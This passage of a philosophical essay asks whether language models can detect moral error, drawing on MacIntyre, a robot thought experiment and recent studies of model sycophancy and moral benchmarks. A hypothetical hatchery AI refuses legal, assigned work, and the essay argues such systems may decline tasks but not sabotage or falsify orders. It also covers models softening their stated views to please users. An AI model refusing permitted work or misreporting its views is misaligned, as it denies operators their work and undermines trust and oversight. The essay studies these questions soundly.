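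A chatbot that thousands of women had separately confided in might now be well placed to detect such a pattern, if its makers let it compare the women's conversations. This would raise obvious privacy problems. The discovery would also come from new testimony rather than existing text.

New concepts can also make people's moral views worse. In 1910 the psychologist Henry Goddard coined the word "moron" for people he considered mildly feeble-minded, and it helped eugenicists describe a danger they thought others had missed. Romdenh-Romluc argues in *Hermeneutical Injustice and the Problem of Authority* that disputes like the one over sexual harassment involve competing views of the world and not just a missing concept, which raises the question of whose view has authority. The disadvantaged group isn't always right, but the women in Farley's group had direct knowledge of what they were naming,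 and courts, employers and accused men could all dispute how the term applied. People whom officials called morons had little chance to object.

### When a tradition fails by its own standards

Sometimes a person has to give up much more than one view. Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that modern people had lost the background to their moral language, had to do this himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* recounts that he was a committed Marxist in the late 1950s, when Marxists around the world learned how many people Stalin's government had killed and deported. He wanted to condemn these crimes but could not appeal to divine law or natural rights, because he had rejected both. Marxism was also failing by its own standards. MacIntyre thought it was meant to make people "masters of their own lives", and Stalinists had turned it into a doctrine for managing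 them. He tried to develop a better Marxist ethics, gave up Marxism, and eventually adopted the views of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas.

In a 1977 essay, MacIntyre called this sort of situation an epistemological crisis. Someone's way of understanding the world stops making sense of what happens, and she realises that she doesn't know what she thought she knew. To resolve the crisis, she needs to find a new theory and also understand how she could reasonably have held her old beliefs and how they misled her so badly.

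MacIntyre later applied the same idea to whole traditions of thought. A tradition's adherents may face a problem that matters by their own standards but that they cannot solve with their own ideas. If a rival tradition can solve it, they can have good reason to accept the rival's solution. He thought such defeats were uncommon, and that even the winning tradition offers only the best standards so far.

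Critics object that this leads to relativism, because each tradition is judged by its own standards. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues that the objection is mistaken. MacIntyre's best reply seems to be that people do not control whether they meet their own standards. Marxists who chose to aim at human freedom could not also choose whether Stalin's prisoners were free. The reply is weaker when a tradition has low standards. A tradition that aimed only at obedience might have counted Stalin's rule as a success.

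A language model could notice some defeats of this kind from text alone by comparing what a tradition's writers promised with reports of what happened, though in Stalin's case those reports took decades to come out. The model would not need to be a Marxist to do this, just as an onlooker can see that White has lost a chess game without playing in it. But MacIntyre thought that nobody can inquire from outside every tradition, and a model that can argue as a Marxist, a liberal or a Thomist on request may not hold any of their standards as its own. If so, it could discover that Marxism had failed without learning that any view of its own was wrong.

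### A robot that can reject its morality

If a machine did have moral standards of its own, it might reject good ones as well as bad ones. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement*, imagines a maintenance robot called MU14 at a military base. Its colleague Frank, who is slightly drunk, is blocking a doorway and won't move. MU14 has three beliefs:

- **A:** Tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
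- **B:** Tasering Frank would be morally impermissible.
- **C:** It is morally good to accept B as a valid verdict on A.

A robot with only beliefs A and B might obey the rule because its makers would dismantle it otherwise. Belief C makes the rule itself a reason to act, and Podschwadek thinks an agent deserves moral praise only if it endorses its norms in this way. But an agent that can form C by reflecting can also give it up. The rules people teach it are incomplete and sometimes conflict, and a clever machine would probably notice. It might repair the rules, improvise, or stop treating morality as a guide to action. Makers could prevent this by shielding the robot's moral rules from reflection, if that is technically possible, but the robot would be good only in the sense that a tool is good when it works well.

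The claim about praise is doubtful. A woman who has thought hard about cruelty and cannot bring herself to approve of it still endorses the norm against it, and most people would admire her for that. Podschwadek's argument works better for moral correction. To correct inherited norms, a machine must be able to reject them, and unless its reflection is infallible, it will sometimes reject one that was right.

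Makers might try to limit the risk by letting a machine add prohibitions but never remove them. Such a machine could have discovered that compulsory sterilisation was wrong, but not that there was nothing wrong with interracial marriage, which Virginia then banned. Some of the prohibitions it added might also be mistakes.

Podschwadek sets aside whether moral theories are true and takes ordinary social morality as his standard. By that standard, a robot that refused to help sterilise Carrie Buck might have counted as a moral failure. His account explains why a machine able to correct its morality could also go wrong, but it gives observers no way to tell whether a machine has corrected its morality or gone wrong.

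### Discovery or malfunction?

Hatcheries that supply egg farms usually kill male chicks because they will never lay eggs, and this is legal in most countries. Suppose a hatchery's planning system stops scheduling the killing and reports that the practice is wrong. The system may have made a moral discovery, but it may also be overreacting to the word "kill" because of its safety training, or repeating a campaign leaflet, or an employee may have talked it into this as a prank.

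Engineers could first change the wording of the request. If the system refuses to schedule "killing" but will schedule "processing", it is reacting to the word. Then they could change the facts. If its stated reason is that chicks suffer, it should object less to destroying eggs before the embryos can feel anything, and should also object to other practices that cause chicks as much pain. A system that passed these tests would at least be acting on the reason it gave.

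MacIntyre's account of how a crisis ends suggests a further test. Someone who has discovered an error should be able to explain why the old view seemed right and how it misled people. The system might say that people accept the practice because few egg buyers know about it. But a language model can invent a plausible story for almost any conclusion, and Brophy warns that models' explanations may be made up after the fact. The explanation is more convincing if people can check it, for example by finding out whether buyers who learn about the practice tend to object.

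Observers have often faced the same difficulty with human reformers. Petro Grigorenko was a Soviet general who campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars. In 1969 Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed him with a paranoid disorder involving "reformist ideas". An earlier panel in Tashkent had found him sane, and American psychiatrists who examined him ten years later found no mental illness. The psychiatrists who treated his moral views as a symptom worked for the government he was criticising. A company has a similar conflict of interest when it examines its own system after the system has condemned one of the company's practices, so outsiders should examine the system too.

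People have also mistaken errors for discoveries. Many eugenicists were confident, well educated and sincere, and thought of themselves as reformers. Some people also act rightly without making any discovery. In an example MacIntyre uses, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although every moral rule he knows forbids it, and he thinks he is doing wrong. A machine that broke a bad rule but could give no reason for doing so would be in much the same position, and an engineer could reasonably call its behaviour a fault even if the result was good.

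Machines are easier to examine than reformers in one respect. Engineers can rerun the hatchery's system without the evidence that chicks feel pain and see whether it still reaches its conclusion, but nobody can test what Grigorenko would have concluded without the Tatars. However, a mistaken reformer usually has to persuade other people before he can do much harm, whereas a system installed in a thousand hatcheries could act on the same mistake in all of them at once.

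This is a reason to restrict what a machine does about its moral conclusions rather than which conclusions it may reach. The hatchery could let its system argue against the killing and even decline to schedule it, but not lock the doors or falsify the orders. Many countries similarly excuse conscientious objectors from fighting but do not allow them to sabotage the army.

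## What do tests of language models show?

The hatchery's engineers could test their system by rewording a request or changing the facts. Researchers have run similar tests on many language models, though usually to answer other questions. These tests could provide evidence about three abilities: giving separate answers to "is it accepted?" and "is it right?", having the concept of moral error, and being open to correction, which means giving up a moral claim for a good reason but not under pressure alone. So far, they provide the most evidence about openness to correction and the least about the concept of moral error.

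### When readers prefer the machine

In 2024 the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published a modified version of the Turing test, in which people try to tell a computer from a human by their words. They showed 299 US adults pairs of moral evaluations of the same act, one written by a person and one by the language model GPT-4. The participants, who did not yet know that a computer had written any of them, rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on most measures. Once the researchers told them, they could usually pick out the computer's evaluations, perhaps because those were better.

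A year later Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

Readers' approval doesn't measure truth, since the judge's dinner guests would have approved of a well-written defence of slavery. It doesn't measure justification either, because readers can like a passage for its tone or length without checking whether its reasons support its conclusion. These studies therefore don't show whether a model has any of the three abilities, although they suggest that many people would take a machine's moral advice seriously.

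Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap for better tests in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), Haas and colleagues think that current tests often show at most moral performance, and that moral competence requires more than acceptable answers. This is a reasonable demand, but a model could meet it without grasping the difference between truth and justification. It might respond consistently to the considerations its society thinks important, as the judge does, and never check whether its society is right about them.

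### Can models find the relevant reasons?

Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about current models. They reanalysed MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark for which philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each moral dilemma. Strong models had scored only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the criteria partly explained these low scores, so they first asked the models to write criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done. For 100 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote lists that covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists.

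GPT-5.4 then checked all 11,450 of the philosophers' criteria against MoReBench's rule that each should describe what most good answers would include. It proposed revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and 44% of the criteria changed. Under the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

It is a problem that models did better under criteria that models had rewritten. The new criteria may be fairer, but they are also easier, and even the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89. Small models also did well at writing criteria. LLaMA 3.2 3B's criteria covered 81% of the philosophers' content, though its analyses scored only 54. Zhu and Lazar infer that small models have a lot of moral knowledge. Another explanation is that a long list of general considerations will cover most of what anybody writes about a dilemma.

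This study mainly concerns the ability to find justifications. The models' lists did contain 829 criteria about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective that the philosophers' lists lacked, compared with 285 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists. But a model can recommend humility about a dilemma without considering that a view everyone accepts might be false. Newer models have superseded the three that wrote the best-known lists.

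In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) studied language models as artificial moral assistants, which help people think through moral problems. They divided the task into two steps: given a case and a value, the assistant works out what the value requires in that case, then checks whether an action meets that requirement. In one case, a terminally ill patient asks a doctor to help him die. The value of sanctity requires the doctor to uphold the sanctity of life, and helping the patient die fails to meet that requirement.

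The researchers tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families, all now superseded. When the models wrote their own reasoning, 17 of the 18 did better at checking actions than at working out requirements. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 98% on checking actions and 80% on working out requirements. These figures are rough, because the program that graded the reasoning agreed with human graders only 75% of the time.

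Working out what a value requires is relevant to the concept of moral error, since someone who knows what cruelty is can notice when her community misapplies the word. But Galatolo and colleagues want "relevant moral authorities" to supply the values. Those authorities would have included the judge in the port case, and the test has no question about whether they are mistaken.

A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with its verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 cases in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Models that reasoned before choosing appealed mostly to duties and rights, while models that chose first and explained afterwards appealed mostly to consequences. If a model produces reasons to fit a verdict it has already given, refuting those reasons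 may not change the verdict. People do this too, but when a model does it, its explanations are poor evidence that it is open to correction.

### Looking for moral categories inside a model

Some researchers examine a model's internal workings instead of its answers. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant together, and classifies the sentence as moral if the total is greater than zero. If the probe correctly classifies sentences it was not trained on, the model's numbers contain information that distinguishes moral sentences from others.

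Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six such probes, one for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory traces moral judgements to concerns about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to separate sentences about its concern from similar but morally neutral sentences. The study used three small open models from the OLMo family, none of which had received further training on ratings.

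Each probe's weights define a direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.26 for the six moral categories and 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral ones, so the models seem to represent the moral categories as distinct but related. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence that the categories form the two groups the theory predicts. However, there are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10.

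None of this shows that a model separates "accepted" from "right", because a probe can learn only the contrast in its training sentences. "Everyone in the port accepts slavery" and "slavery is wrong" are both about morality, so a probe that separates moral sentences from neutral ones might treat them alike. A researcher looking for the other distinction would need examples like these:

| | Accepted in ancient Rome | Condemned in ancient Rome |
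|---|---|---|
| Right | Keeping a promise to a friend | Helping a slave escape from a brutal master |
| Wrong | Killing prisoners for entertainment | Murdering one's father |

A probe for rightness would have to separate the rows while ignoring the columns. Even then, it would detect what the researcher considers right, since she would have supplied the labels. It would also show only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it when answering questions.

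In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) changed the internal numbers of 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models while the models were running, to find out what information they use when they answer. Newer versions have replaced most of these models. Pushing the numbers in the direction associated with a moral category shifted the models' answers in predictable ways. This is better evidence of what the models use than a probe alone can provide.

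Yu and colleagues also compared moral wrongs with breaches of social convention, which children learn to tell apart. But someone can distinguish morals from manners and still assume that his society's morals are correct, as the judge does about slavery. The study therefore gives some evidence that models can learn moral categories from text alone, but not that they have the concept of moral error.

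### Confident wording and weak support

In Brandom's terms, a speaker who sounds more certain than her evidence allows has taken on a commitment she isn't entitled to. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to measure this mismatch in 225 argumentative texts. Human experts wrote a third, other people wrote a third, and the rest came from GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded.

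A language model counted rhetorical devices, such as lists of three parallel phrases, along with two kinds of hedging. Genuine hedges limit a claim or point to evidence for it, as in "some studies suggest". Performed hedges sound uncertain without doing either. For each text, Bakhshi calculated

mismatch = (rhetorical devices × performed hedges) ÷ (genuine hedges + 1),

with each quantity counted per sentence. The average was 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for other people and 0.017 for models. The models used performed hedges about twice as often as either group of people. They also ended 24% of their texts by leaving the question open, while experts did so in under 3%.

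The score is less closely tied to evidence than its name suggests. The average number of genuine hedges per sentence was between 0.18 and 0.28 in all three groups, so the denominator hardly varied and the score mostly measures how often flourishes and empty hedges occur together. The models used more genuine hedges than the non-expert writers, perhaps because Bakhshi had told them to engage honestly with uncertainty. Nobody fully checked the counts against human readers' judgments, and the texts were not specifically about ethics.

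Still, the result is a useful warning about how to test openness to correction. A model that often writes "this remains an open question" may sound willing to give up a mistaken claim, but the only way to find out is to give it a reason to do so.

### Giving way under pressure

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether nine models would change their answers when told, without any argument, that experts or most people disagreed. Half of these nudges pointed towards the answer the benchmark counted as correct, and half away from it.

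On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers after a helpful nudge and abandoned 32% of their right answers after a misleading one. On moral questions, both figures were about 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models yield to moral pressure whether or not it would improve their answers.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, about what random guessing between two options would give. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, "helpful" and "misleading" nudges should succeed equally often, because both oppose the answer the model gave. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% is low enough to suggest a problem with the questions or their format.

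This objection does not apply to another result from the study. When a model had given its answer a probability above 90%, misleading nudges overturned 41% of answers on moral questions and 19% on factual ones. An expert's disagreement can be a reason to reconsider, but it is hard to see why it should be a better reason in ethics, where experts are harder to identify. This is evidence that the models lacked openness to correction.

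Misleading nudges changed the models' moral answers 37% of the time, and 51% of the time when the models were asked to reason first. Telling them to judge independently lowered the rate to 16%, but they also accepted fewer helpful nudges. The nine models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which are now old.

Newer models show a more complicated pattern. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both since superseded), to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then gave each model an argument for a different position. When that position was one or two points from the model's first answer, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap on average. When it was four or more points away, they closed only 7% to 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the more distant position in 157 trials.

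Wang and Koch checked that the arguments for distant positions were not just less persuasive, and found that the pattern largely disappeared on a small set of factual questions. An agent that resists distant views and only ever changes its own slightly may be unable to correct a large mistake. If the judge had reasoned this way, Woolman might have persuaded him to support milder floggings but not to oppose slavery.

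Models also change their verdicts depending on whom they are talking to. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent evaluations of online posts with their replies to the user. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were more agreeable or less committal in their replies. On posts defending unpopular opinions, they often moved from disagreement to partial agreement but rarely to full agreement. A tactful friend might similarly soften a criticism, but she would be misleading us if she presented the softened version as her real opinion.

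These experiments show that models change their moral answers under social pressure, but not that they give up *correct* moral judgements. Kim and Flanigan's models did no better than chance before the pressure, and Wang and Koch chose dilemmas that they think have no correct answer.

### "Most people think so" and "it is right"

No known published study has asked language models both whether people accept a practice and whether it is right, and then checked whether the answers vary independently. Kim and Flanigan's majority nudges come closest, but a model that changes its answer because most people disagree may be treating popularity as evidence of rightness rather than confusing the two.

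Indirect evidence suggests that models do not simply repeat majority opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 short moral stories that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each developer's larger models were further from the American average than its smaller ones. This counts against the idea that models simply reflect American public opinion more accurately as they become more capable. The models could still be repeating the opinions of a smaller group, such as the people who write most of the text online or rate chatbots' answers.

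An older psychological questionnaire, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, comes closer to testing the distinction. At the stage Kohlberg called "post-conventional", people judge their society's rules by principles they think any society should respect. Language models can score well on the questionnaire, but *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that their scores fall substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt. A person who understood why a law is unjust should still understand this when asked about it in another language, such as Hindi.

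### Do ethics benchmarks assume an answer to metaethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical a system is. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, so an ethics benchmark requires moral facts that we can know. Researchers who build one therefore assume moral realism, usually without defending it.

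LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. A system that matched those choices would agree with the players' average opinion, but the players might be wrong. They also point out that philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, so it is odd to use dilemmas in a test with set answers. They recommend testing whether a system respects particular values and stating whose values they are.

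This is a fair objection to anyone who calls a system ethical because of its score. It doesn't apply to Kim and Flanigan, who say they do not treat their benchmark's labels as objective moral truth. But the claim that benchmarking would be impossible if moral realism were false is too strong. Habermas thought moral claims could be mistaken even without realist moral facts, and someone who agrees with him could in principle compare a system's answers with what people would accept in a free and inclusive discussion. Nobody could be certain of every correct answer, but realists have that problem too.

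The objection is also weaker against a test of whether a system distinguishes truth from justification. A logic teacher doesn't need to know which conclusions are true to test whether students understand that a valid argument can have a false conclusion. Similarly, researchers don't need to agree on what is right to test whether a system's answers about what is right depend on what it has read about what people accept. Such a test still makes some metaethical assumptions. A relativist might, on principle, give the same answer when asked whether something is right and whether it is accepted, so researchers would need to ask the system to explain its answers before concluding that it was confused.

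### A better test

A test of the three abilities could have three parts. The first would use matched questions about invented societies, so that a model could not repeat what historians have written. Suppose that on an island, widows must give their land to their husbands' brothers. Researchers would tell the model in one conversation that 90% of the islanders, including most widows, approve of the rule, and in another that only 10% do. Each time, they would ask whether the islanders accept the rule and whether it is wrong.

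If a model keeps the questions apart, changing how many people approve of the rule should have a large effect on its probability of answering "accepted" and a much smaller effect on its probability of answering "wrong". The second effect needn't be zero, because the widows' approval might be relevant to whether the rule wrongs them. Researchers could therefore also vary the approval of people whom the rule doesn't affect. They should also include conventions, such as which hand to greet people with, where the effect on "wrong" should be large.

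The second part would test openness to correction with good and bad counterarguments. Researchers would first record the model's own verdict, as in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), so they could tell whether it changed. In other trials they could insert each possible verdict in turn as if the model had given it, and compare the model's responses to pressure and to a neutral remark. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses both controls, which help separate the effect of pressure from the effect of continuing the conversation.

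The model would then receive one of four replies. If it had called the man sawing at a sailor's leg cruel, the replies might be:

- **Neutral remark:** "Please give your final answer."
- **Pressure:** "Most experts disagree with you."
- **Bad argument:** "The man is the captain's cousin, so what he is doing isn't cruel."
- **Good argument:** "The leg is gangrenous and he is a surgeon trying to save the sailor's life."

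Real examples would have to be subtler, and the bad arguments would have to be as long and fluent as the good ones. Philosophers with different moral views could grade the arguments in advance by whether their premises are true and support the conclusion. The important figure is the difference between how often good and bad arguments change the model's verdict. A model that changed its verdict after 70% of good arguments and 65% of bad ones would be compliant, while one that did so after 70% of good arguments and 10% of bad ones would be open to correction, at least within a conversation.

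The third part would test the concept of moral error by training a model only on text from before a moral reform. Text written before 1770 would suit the example of the judge's port, but there might not be enough of it to train a capable model. Far more text exists from before 1975, when Carmita Wood's group named sexual harassment. Researchers could describe what the professor did to Wood and ask the model whether the benefits office was right to call her reasons for leaving "personal".

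The researchers would have to remove modern introductions and footnotes from old books. They also could not train the model on ordinary ratings, because today's raters know about sexual harassment and might teach the model their views. Instead, the model could learn to answer questions from examples about cookery or geography. The researchers should also train a second version without the writings of feminists and the complaints of working women, to find out whether the model depends on people who had already seen the mistake.

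Later opinion is an unreliable standard for grading a model's moral judgements. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and a model trained on earlier text might approve of it by anticipating the next generation's views. The test should therefore include reforms that people later regretted. It should also include accepted practices that hardly anyone has come to condemn, because otherwise a model could find every error by condemning everything.

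| Result | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Stated approval changes the answer about acceptance but has little effect on the answer about rightness | The model gives separate answers, even about societies it has never read about | That it knows what would make an accepted practice wrong |
| Both answers change together | The model does not keep the questions apart in this setting | That no trained system could |
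| Good arguments change its verdicts much more often than bad arguments or pressure | It is open to correction within a conversation | That the correction lasts, or that anyone can hold the model to its new claim |
| Good and bad arguments work equally well | It is not open to correction | That it lacks the concept of moral error, which the judge had |
| The older model finds the mistake and gives good reasons, without condemning everything | A record can teach the concept of moral error, so the first half of premise 4 is false | That the model is right about today's disputed practices |
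| The older model defends the accepted view | This record and this training were not enough | That no record could be, since most people at the time defended it too |

If only the version of the older model that had read the women's complaints found the mistake, it would still have learned about a moral error from a record. Most human reformers also listened to complaints before they saw what was wrong. But the women who first complained had noticed the wrong without reading about it, and this result would give no reason to think the model could have done the same.
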